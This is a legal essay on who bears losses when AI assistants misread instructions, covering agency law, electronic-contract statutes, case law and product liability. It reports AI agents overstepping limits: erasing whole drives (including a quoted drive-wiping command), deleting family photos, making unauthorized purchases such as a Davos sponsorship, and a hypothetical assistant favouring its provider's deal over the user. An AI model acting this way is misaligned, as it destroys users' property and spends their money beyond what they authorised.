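When both sides acted honestly, one reason to make the principal pay is that the principal wrote the instruction and could have made it clearer, as Lord Chelmsford argued. Dalley argues more broadly in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law, which lets people act through others, should not also let them escape the consequences of that choice. If the guess had turned out well, the principal would have kept the profit, whereas an agent on commission would have earned only a fee.

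The first reason is weaker when the agent is the expert. A firm that bought sugar in Mauritius every day might see at once that a letter would cause trouble in that market, even if the Liverpool merchant who wrote it did not. Asking him by letter would have taken weeks. In some later decisions, courts expected agents to ask first if they could see the ambiguity and easily reach the principal.

### Filling a gap to the agent's own advantage

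An agent may choose between two reasonable readings, but not because one pays the agent better. Under § 8.01 of the Restatement, the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work (§ 8.02) or deal with the principal as an adverse party (§ 8.03). Under § 2.02, loyalty is part of the context for reading an instruction. A reading that favours the agent at the principal's expense is therefore unreasonable, even if the words permit it.

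Suppose the menagerie's agent spends the $100,000 on animals from the agent's own farm. Even if the price is fair and the owner likes the animals, the agent has sold to the owner without permission, because "as you see fit" doesn't authorize such a sale. Under § 8.06, the principal's consent protects the agent only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work.

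DeMott compares this to consent to what would otherwise be an intentional wrong. Such consent counts only if the person was actually willing for the act to happen. Agreeing to have an agent does not mean agreeing to everything the agent might do. A principal who never thought about the agent's commission cannot have consented to it, so an agent cannot rely on the principal's silence here the way Smith could.

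Trade custom can often fill a gap in an instruction, but courts are wary of customs that favour the agent. In *Robinson v Mollett* (1874), a principal ordered 50 tons of tallow through brokers. Brokers in that trade customarily bought a larger quantity in their own names and divided it among their customers. The House of Lords held that the custom did not bind a principal who was unaware of it, because it would have turned the broker from the principal's agent into a seller with opposing interests.

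All of this protection applies only if the other party is an agent. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, which concerned a service that let customers bid for hotel rooms. A customer chose the dates, the area, a minimum star rating and a price, and Priceline chose the hotel. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference in addition to its stated fee. It did not tell customers this. The customers argued that Priceline was their travel agent and owed them an agent's loyalty. They lost because the court did not accept that it was their agent.

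A contract can also narrow the duty. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a Bermuda case that Reynolds and Tan discuss, an estate agent did not tell a client who was selling a house that the buyer of a nearby house wanted more property in the area and might pay more. The agent was not liable, because estate agents act for many sellers at once and the contract implicitly excluded a duty to share that information. Reynolds and Tan doubt the reasoning and contrast the case with one from New Zealand, in which an estate agent was liable for not telling a seller that the buyer renovated and resold houses. That agent seems to have hoped for more business from the buyer.

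### When the principal keeps the benefit

A principal can also take on a loss by ratifying, or accepting, what the agent did without authority. Reynolds and Tan describe ratification as giving authority retrospectively. The principal can ratify an act by saying so, or by behaving as if it had been authorised all along.

The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1916) considered a dispute over pecans that an agent had bought from De Bautte. The principals had a letter from the agent about the purchase, and they brought the pecans up from the river bank to their store, then weighed and examined them. The court said that a principal who learns that an agent has exceeded authority must repudiate the act immediately, before the third party acts on it, or the law will treat the principal as having ratified it. In the Australian paper case, Griffith allowed a little more time. If the manufacturer knew of the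 contract and did not object within a reasonable period, a jury could infer that it had agreed. Without a time limit, a principal could wait to see whether the market rose and then keep only the profitable deals.

A principal's silence counts as approval only if the principal knows what happened or has reason to look into it. The American Law Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, reports a case about a marketing firm that had broken a telephone-marketing law. One defendant had an agency relationship with the firm but was not bound by the firm's acts, because it did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

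Ratification also has to cover the whole transaction. If an agent told to buy white oak instead buys every tree on a piece of land at a dollar each, the principal cannot keep the oaks at a dollar and return the rest, because the seller set that price for the whole lot.

Ratification normally ends the principal's claim against the agent too, since the act now counts as authorised. A person who knowingly cooks the expensive eggs that a human assistant bought without permission would have trouble demanding the money back. The menagerie's owner would be in a similar position after putting the cobras on display. Feeding the cobras while looking for a buyer is different, because the owner is only trying to limit the loss.

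Under an exception in section 4.02 of the Restatement, a principal who ratifies a deal to avoid a loss is bound to the third party but can still claim against the agent. If a human assistant had agreed to the Davos sponsorship, Heyneman's payment of nearly 4,000 euros would probably not have ratified it, because he had refused the 24,000-franc deal and paid a smaller sum to attend. Even if he had accepted the whole sponsorship to avoid a greater loss, he could still have claimed the cost from the assistant.

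## Is the user bound by what the assistant agreed to?

An ordinary purchase by an AI assistant will usually bind the user if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. American law treats software as a tool of the person who uses it, so showing that the assistant misread an instruction rarely helps the user. The user has a better chance by showing that the seller knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. Most of this has to come from older rules, because in August 2026 a federal appeals court observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

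### The assistant as a tool

Under § 1.04 of the Restatement of Agency, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes companies, governments and anything else that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment to that section excludes software: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction.

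Treating an AI assistant as a tool removes a protection that principals normally have. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document and spends $150. If the extra spending was outside the agent's authority, a human agent has to pay the $50 difference. If an AI assistant places the same order, the law treats the order as the user's own because a tool has no authority to exceed, and the courier can ask the user for the full $150.

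Courts applied similar reasoning to businesses long before AI assistants existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed policy and backdated it to before his accident. The insurer argued that the reinstatement did not bind it, but the federal appeals court disagreed, writing that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." This reasoning is more convincing when applied to an insurer that programmed its own computer than to someone who subscribes to an assistant and cannot see how it works.

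Even on this view, the user can sometimes escape a deal through the law of mistake. Under § 153 of the Restatement of Contracts, a party can cancel a contract if they were mistaken about a basic assumption and the mistake makes the deal materially worse for them. They must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has imagined an AI agent ordering a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria that receives such an order from a private address has reason to suspect a mistake, but a shop that sells one customer a dozen eggs does not, even at a very high price.

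The user must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. Under § 154, people take on that risk if they know their knowledge is limited and go ahead anyway. A seller could argue that anyone who lets an assistant shop unsupervised has done this. The argument works well for details the user knowingly left open, such as the brand or the exact price, but less well when the assistant does something of a kind the user never considered, such as buying a sponsorship when asked to arrange a speech.

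### Borrowing the rules for human agents

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued instead for treating the user as a principal, whom the software could bind only within its actual or apparent authority. One failure they discuss is an "induction error", in which software generalises from contracts its user accepts to one the user would reject. This is close to overlooking a user's preference.

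The two approaches differ most clearly over what the assistant says about itself. Suppose an assistant tells a seller that it has full authority to agree on a price. Under agency rules, a human agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it, so the seller would also need some sign from the user. If the assistant is only a tool, its message counts as the user's own, and the seller can rely on it unless something looks wrong.

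Riedl and Desai borrow from agency law more cautiously, since they don't regard software as equivalent to a human agent. They compare an agent's implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, because both concern how to act on incomplete instructions. They call an assistant that exceeds its user's wishes an "errant tool" and give the egg purchase as one example.

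In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reject the direct use of agency law. They treat it as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and then look for technical ways to meet those goals. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An assistant buying through a seller's API can buy only what the API allows. If a conference's booking API sold tickets but not sponsorships, for example, an assistant could not buy a sponsorship through it, whatever it had inferred about the user's wishes. This limit does not apply to an assistant negotiating by email.

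Riedl and Desai also want developers to build loyalty into alignment. They describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the assistant's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer, and the assistant has followed the literal instruction because both prices are under the limit.

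This is useful advice for developers, but a court can't use it to decide whether the seller can keep the money. A serious objection to courts using the agency rules themselves is that nobody can sue software. Under § 6.10 of the Restatement of Agency, someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises the third party that they have the power to do so, and owes damages if they don't. If an assistant lacks authority and the user escapes the deal, the seller has no human agent to sue. Courts that adopted only the limits on authority would therefore move losses from users to sellers without giving sellers the remedy that normally comes with them.

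Software cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay damages, but the company that provides the assistant can. The company could therefore be treated as the user's legal agent, and the assistant as its tool. If the assistant went beyond what the user had authorised, the company could owe damages to the seller if the deal did not bind the user, or to the user if apparent authority made it binding. This approach would suit a shopping service that chooses sellers for its customers and takes a commission, but not OpenClaw users who run the software themselves, because no company is acting for them.

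A court would still have to find that the provider had agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. Priceline's customers failed on a similar point when they argued that the company was their travel agent. A provider will probably state in its terms that it is not an agent. This would make the user's case harder but would not decide it, because under § 1.02 courts look at the actual relationship and not just the label the parties gave it.

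### What a seller can reasonably believe

Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with someone else's agent. Under § 2.03 of the Restatement of Agency, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent "or other actor" has authority, and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The agent's private instructions do not matter if the third party had no way of knowing them. The words "other actor" allow the rule to cover people who were never agents, but the Restatement's definition of a person excludes software, so a court would have to extend the rule to AI assistants by analogy.

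A shop could usually meet this test. Suppose a user opens an account, saves a card and a delivery address, and gives the assistant the password. The shop then receives an order through that account for goods it normally sells to households. The user's conduct gave the shop reason to believe the order was genuine, and the shop could not have known that the user wanted only a price comparison. For routine shopping, the agency approach and the tool approach therefore both bind the user to the contract.

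The seller's position is weaker when the order is unusual. A furniture shop that receives an order for 40 identical sofas to a one-bedroom flat should check before sending them. A seller also has less to rely on when the user has only let the assistant send emails, because that permission doesn't suggest the assistant is allowed to spend a large sum.

Whether the seller knows it is dealing with software could matter a great deal. The seller can argue that the user chose to send an AI assistant to negotiate and should accept the result. But the seller may also know that assistants make purchases nobody approved, as models often did in the tests by Shimizu and colleagues. As such failures become better known, sellers will find it harder to justify accepting a large and unusual commitment from an assistant without asking the user to confirm it.

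Some assistants don't reveal that they are software or whom they are acting for. Riedl and Desai call this the "disclosure problem". In agency law, it matters whether a third party knows that a principal exists, because the third party may want to decide whether to do business with that person. A seller who believes the user wrote the assistant's emails has no reason to ask about the limits of an assistant's authority, and is in much the same position as any seller who receives an email from a customer.

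### Statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every American state except New York has adopted it. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Under § 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A user therefore cannot escape a contract just by proving that they were unaware of it when the assistant made it.

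Section 14 establishes that a contract can be formed this way, but it does not make every output of an assistant binding, and it leaves the contract's terms to other law. Under § 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". An official comment gives the example of a business computer that orders goods when it receives certain stock information, within limits the business has set. That example differs considerably from an assistant deciding overnight that its user needs a corporate sponsorship.

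In a comment on the definition of "electronic agent", the drafters wrote that artificial intelligence might one day allow programs to act autonomously and not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also leaves room for interpretation. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but does not define when an action is attributable.

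UETA § 10(2) also lets an individual undo the effect of an "error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. A typical case is someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shopping site that has no review page. The individual must notify the other side promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot remove this right by contract.

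The rule fits AI assistants badly. When an assistant buys the wrong thing, the user's own software, rather than the user, has made the error in dealing with the shop's software. Many shopping sites also show a review page before payment, so the shop could argue that it offered a chance to correct the error and the assistant clicked past it. A court could read § 10(2) broadly to protect a consumer here, but on its wording the user would more likely have to rely on the general law of mistake.

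The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with unexpected actions more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation that has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law's starting point resembles the tool view. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute an automated system's actions, they follow that agreement. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

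The model law makes an exception if the person an action is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it. The other party then cannot rely on the action. If someone asks an assistant to book any hotel in Lisbon and it chooses a chain they dislike, the booking stands, because they could reasonably have expected that this might happen. If the assistant instead rents the hotel's ballroom for a week, the user could hardly have expected it, but the hotel can still rely on the booking unless it knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

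This approach comes closer than UETA to addressing unstated preferences, because it depends on both what the user could have foreseen and what the seller could have noticed. But the user still bears the loss when an assistant does something bizarre that looks normal from outside.

### Quoine and Air Canada

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a mistake in automated trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside market prices. This led the exchange's software to close some customers' positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price on offer. The only offers left were from B2C2, at fallback prices of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

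Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake and that B2C2 could not keep the profit. Software cannot know that someone else is mistaken, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set the high fallback prices in case the program lost its market data, and had not expected other traders to buy at those prices by mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

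Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and concluded that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test is better for AI assistants. The majority could consider what the programmer knew because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always did what its code specified for a given input. The people who train a language model don't choose its reply to a particular seller, so knowing what they knew would help little in judging a particular deal.

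*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a company's own chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The page it linked to said the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

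The tribunal decided the case against Air Canada as negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information on which he relied. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, although people often describe the case as one in which a chatbot promised a fare and the airline had to honour it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

The case gives a seller little help against a consumer. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to deal with its customers, and it could check what the chatbot told them. A consumer normally has no comparable control over an AI assistant. The ruling would be more useful to a user whose assistant relied on something a shop's chatbot had said. Some businesses accept such losses without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices that the company's AI sales and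 customer service tools had quoted to customers.

### Does an assistant inherit its user's permission?

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity raised the question of whether a customer's AI assistant can enter the customer's Amazon account, as the customer can. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can search for and buy products. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

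The trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found the user's permission was not enough without Amazon's.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. It held that neither the assistant nor Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who had accessed them, using the tool. The court therefore did not decide whether permission passes from the user to the assistant.

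This conclusion depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court drew on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. According to EFF, the court found that Perplexity did not have enough control to count as the one entering Amazon's site, even though it received information about users' accounts and used that information to direct the assistant.

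Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ if the provider's own servers contact the website. That could matter for OpenAI's Operator, the agent that bought the eggs, because it used a browser running on OpenAI's servers rather than on the user's computer.

The ruling helps users in one respect, because the judges interpreted the statute narrowly, partly out of concern that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. But if the customer is the one who enters the site, the customer may also be the one breaking its rules, and the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in comments he added to McCarthy's article where this leaves Perplexity's users if Amazon decides to pursue them.

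Goldman also thinks the opinion invites courts to examine more closely what each provider does for its users. A provider that does enough could legally count as the one acting, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. The judges limited their decision to access under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. They also decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so the case continues. Amazon again asked the court to block the assistant, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

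The ruling does not decide who has to pay for a purchase. But its reasoning fits the Restatement's comment on software, and a seller could cite both to argue that an assistant's actions at checkout are also the user's own.

### The Davos sponsorship under each rule

Sebastian Heyneman's case is harder than a routine purchase because the deal was large and the seller was a person who could have asked questions. The table covers only the case where the businessman and the assistant had agreed on all the important terms. If they still expected to sign a formal contract, there may have been no binding deal under any of these rules.

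| Rule | What would decide the question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Software as a tool, with the law of mistake | Whether the businessman had reason to suspect a mistake, and whether Heyneman had taken on the risk of one | The deal binds Heyneman unless he can show that the businessman should have suspected |
| Agency rules by analogy | Whether anything Heyneman himself did suggested that the assistant could spend 24,000 francs | The deal probably does not bind him |
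| UETA § 14 | Whether a contract can form without human review | It can, so being asleep is no defence |
| UETA § 10(2) | Whether Heyneman made an error in dealing with the seller's software | The rule does not help him, because the seller was a person |
| UNCITRAL model law | Whether he could have expected the purchase, and whether the businessman should have known that he did not | He has a good case if the businessman knew he was dealing with software |
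| *Quoine* | What the human being on the seller's side knew | The court can ask the businessman directly and has no need to look for a programmer |
| *Moffatt* | Whether a company has to answer for its own chatbot | It gives the businessman little help, because Heyneman was not running a chatbot for customers |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who "accesses" a website | It does not apply to a negotiation, though the businessman could borrow its description of software as a tool |

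The tool view and the agency view give different answers because they treat the assistant's messages differently. On the tool view, the messages are Heyneman's own, so he offered to buy a sponsorship and the businessman accepted his word. On the agency view, they are only an agent's claims, so the businessman needed some sign from Heyneman himself, and Heyneman's private request to his assistant cannot be one.

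Under either view, much would depend on whether the businessman knew he was dealing with software. If the emails came from Heyneman's own address under his name, the businessman could reasonably treat them as Heyneman's. If they came from an assistant that identified itself as one, a five-figure commitment agreed overnight was a good reason to ask Heyneman to confirm.

What the businessman knew about his customer also matters. The Star's *AI agents* (2026) describes Heyneman as the founder of a tiny technology start-up in San Francisco. Founders do buy sponsorships, so the purchase would not have looked absurd, as an order for a thousand pizzas would. But the smaller the company looked, the more reason the businessman had to check whether it really meant to spend that much.

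A court might also apply Swiss law, since the seller and the event were both in Switzerland. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, a party can refuse to be bound by a contract they made in fundamental error, such as by promising far more than they intended. If the error came from their own carelessness, they owe the other side compensation, unless the other side knew or should have known of the error. If a Swiss court treated the assistant's mistake as Heyneman's, he could avoid paying the 24,000 francs but might have to cover what the businessman had spent in reliance on the deal.

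## When is a wrong guess a defect in the product?

A wrong guess counts as a product defect only if it results from an unsafe design or a missing warning. Even then, product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property, but not money spent on something the user didn't want. A user who loses files may therefore have a claim, but one left with an unwanted plane ticket does not. A user with a claim can sue a developer they have no contract with, and in many states they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

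### What the Antigravity user asked for

On 27 November 2025, Google's Antigravity, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software, erased a user's entire D drive. The user, a Greek photographer and graphic designer known publicly as Tassos M, was building an app to sort photos by rating. He knew only a little programming, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025).

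Futurism reports that the agent told Tassos they had to delete the cache, a store of temporary files, before restarting the app's server. He asked it to do so, according to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command it ran as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation or using the Recycle Bin. He could not recover the deleted files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive.

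The agent seems to have targeted the wrong folder rather than misjudged what he wanted. It reported this mistake afterwards, and the command is consistent with that explanation. For an example of a wrong guess, suppose a user asks an assistant to free up space, and it deletes a folder of holiday videos because they are large and nobody has opened them for years. The command runs correctly, but the user wanted to keep the videos. A court could easily recognise the Antigravity deletion as a malfunction, but the user who lost the videos would have to argue that the assistant should have known to keep them or asked first.

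### Two tests for a defective design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts distinguish faults in single copies of a product from faults in its design or warnings. All users of a program normally receive the same code, so claims about software tend to concern design or warnings.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test comes from a comment to § 402A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

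Antigravity would probably fail this test, since no ordinary user expects a request to clear a cache to erase a drive. The holiday videos are a harder case, because people who ask for more space know that something has to be deleted. A provider's promises also affect what consumers expect, so OpenAI's announcement that Operator should ask before ordering would help a user like Fowler. But California limits the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and a provider would argue that AI agents are too technical for that.

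The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under § 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the user must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts consider how likely and serious the harm was, what the alternative would have cost and how it would have affected the product's usefulness. The alternative must have been practicable, but nobody needs to have sold it before.

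States differ on which test to use. The Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to require proof of an alternative design. California accepts either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Under the risk-utility test, one wrong guess proves little, because an assistant with the same design may have guessed correctly thousands of times. The user has to identify a design change that would have made bad guesses rarer or less harmful. One such change is to make the agent check for missing information before starting. In the iPhone experiment by Ning and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 drew out more than three times as many of the details only the user knew when it had to do this. A court could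 treat this as evidence that a safer design was practicable, although the agent also asked more unnecessary questions.

### Is a confirmation step a reasonable alternative?

Yao argues that an assistant should have to describe any high-risk act and get the user's approval before carrying it out. A provider could hardly call this unworkable because, as Yao points out, the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they run commands. But these approvals are mainly for technical risks, and a tool that requires approval before deleting a file may not require it before agreeing to a large payment.

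The user also has to show that the step would have prevented the loss. In the case of the deleted family photographs, Claude Cowork asked the user, Nick Davidov, for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he gave it. That permission did not cover the photographs, which the assistant then deleted while trying to rename their folder, according to dev.ua. Tassos might have approved the Antigravity command if the agent had displayed it, since a beginner may not know what `rmdir /s /q d:\` does.

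For deletions, a stronger alternative is a sandbox, which prevents the agent from reaching files outside its project. In the forum thread *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user of the coding tool Cursor described a loss much like Tassos's. A staff member called it part of a "known class of bugs". Two Windows command programs interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, so a folder's address can shrink to that of the whole drive. They added that Cursor had no file sandbox on Windows like those available on macOS and Linux. A plaintiff could cite the macOS and Linux sandboxes as proof that a safer design was possible, and Cursor could reply that it would have to build the Windows version differently.

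Someone else in the thread suggested a check that would interrupt users less. Before deleting anything, the program would list the affected files, and it would ask for approval only if some were outside the project or the total exceeded a limit. The check would also have given users information they could understand.

The provider would mainly object that constant questions make an assistant slow and annoying. One Cursor user complained that almost everything needed manual confirmation under the more cautious setting. If people respond by approving everything unread, the extra safety disappears. This is a good reason not to ask before every command, but a weak reason not to ask before an agent erases a drive.

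A provider can also argue that the user chose not to be asked. Tassos had been using Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without his approval. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school-bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and a reversing bus then injured one of the company's drivers. The court sided with the manufacturer, holding that a buyer may decide whether to include a safety feature if the buyer knows the product thoroughly, knows the feature is available and can weigh the risks of going without it. The product must also be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses.

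A software company that turns off approvals on a test machine with nothing valuable on it would meet these conditions. Tassos probably would not, because he was a beginner and Google had advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals. According to Windows Central, he said that nothing during set-up had suggested safeguards such as a backup or a restricted environment. Yao would count an informed, specific choice of autonomous mode against the user, but would not treat one general setting as permission for every act with serious legal consequences.

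### Warnings and vague instructions

A product can also be defective because the provider failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. A provider that knows which conditions lead its assistant to delete files can warn users when they turn off the safeguards. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point $HOME, the setting that records where a user's personal files are, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real folder by mistake.

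Such reports make it harder for a provider to call the next deletion unforeseeable. In the same month, a user reported in *CRITICAL BUG* (2026) that Antigravity had wiped the main drive of a Windows laptop. By then, Google had known of Tassos's loss for more than seven months.

A missing warning matters only if a warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, a user who did not read the product's warnings, or already knew of the danger, cannot win a failure-to-warn claim. Even an adequate warning may not protect the provider. Under a comment to § 2 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a provider that can reasonably remove a danger by design should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of it in place. A participant in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* similarly wrote that a warning lets a company say "we told you" but "does not make the design safe".

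A vague instruction is not really misuse of the assistant, though the provider might argue that it is. Providers sell assistants as a way to get things done from a short request, so a user who says "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week", to take Yao's example, is using the product as intended. Someone who alters the software to remove its approval step is much closer to misuse. Even if a vague instruction were misuse, courts expect manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee, such as people standing on chairs. A vague request can still be careless, which may reduce what the user recovers without defeating the claim.

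### Is an AI assistant a product?

A wrong guess can be a product defect only if the assistant is legally a product. The *Restatement (Third)* defines products mainly as tangible goods, and courts have generally refused to apply product liability to words and ideas, including those in *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games. Courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

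A federal court in Florida applied these rules to an AI chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app, Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that it provided a service. In May 2025, the judge held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. The alleged defects included having no age check and no way to exclude indecent content. The judge drew on an earlier Florida decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a case brought by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

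The distinction between an app's features and the content of its conversations should help users whose assistants delete files, because the harm comes from an act rather than from what the assistant says. Their best claim would be that the product lacked safeguards. If they claim that the guess itself was the defect, the provider could argue that the guess is closer to conversational content than to a feature of the app. The argument that an assistant is a service rather than a product is stronger for a booking assistant, which does much the same work as a travel agent.

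The judge also let Garcia's claim against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. The maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective. A company that only supplies a language model may therefore not be liable when another firm builds an assistant around it and leaves out the confirmation step.

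The judge in *Garcia* was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that she refused to let the defendants appeal at that stage. The parties later settled, and no trial or appeal has tested her answer on whether the chatbot was a product. Mondaq describes that question as still open, which understates what she decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as part of a wider trend in which courts look at what software does and how companies designed it.

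More rulings may come from the twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Companies still argue that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product. In a California case, Google argued that chatbots are unsuited to product liability because their outputs change, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). These disputes are about conversations that allegedly led to suicide or violence, so even a clear ruling might leave questions about assistants that buy or delete things.

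The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Under California's AB 316, defendants cannot avoid liability just by showing that the AI acted autonomously, but the law does not make an assistant a product.

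### When the only loss is money

Even a user who proves a defect usually can't recover pure economic loss under product liability law, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury or property damage. The US Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The court held that such losses belong to contract law, because the buyer has not received what they paid for, and buyers and sellers can agree in advance who bears that risk. It also worried that manufacturers could otherwise face unlimited claims. Most states follow a similar rule.

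This excludes most wrong bookings and purchases. Fowler's expensive eggs were not dangerous, and Heyneman's payment to attend Davos damaged nothing he owned. Even if Heyneman could show that a spending cap or confirmation step would have been a safer design, he would still have to overcome this rule. The court's reasoning suits two shipping companies better than a consumer who clicked through a provider's terms, yet courts apply the rule to consumers too. The AI LEAD Act would change this, because its definition of harm includes financial injury.

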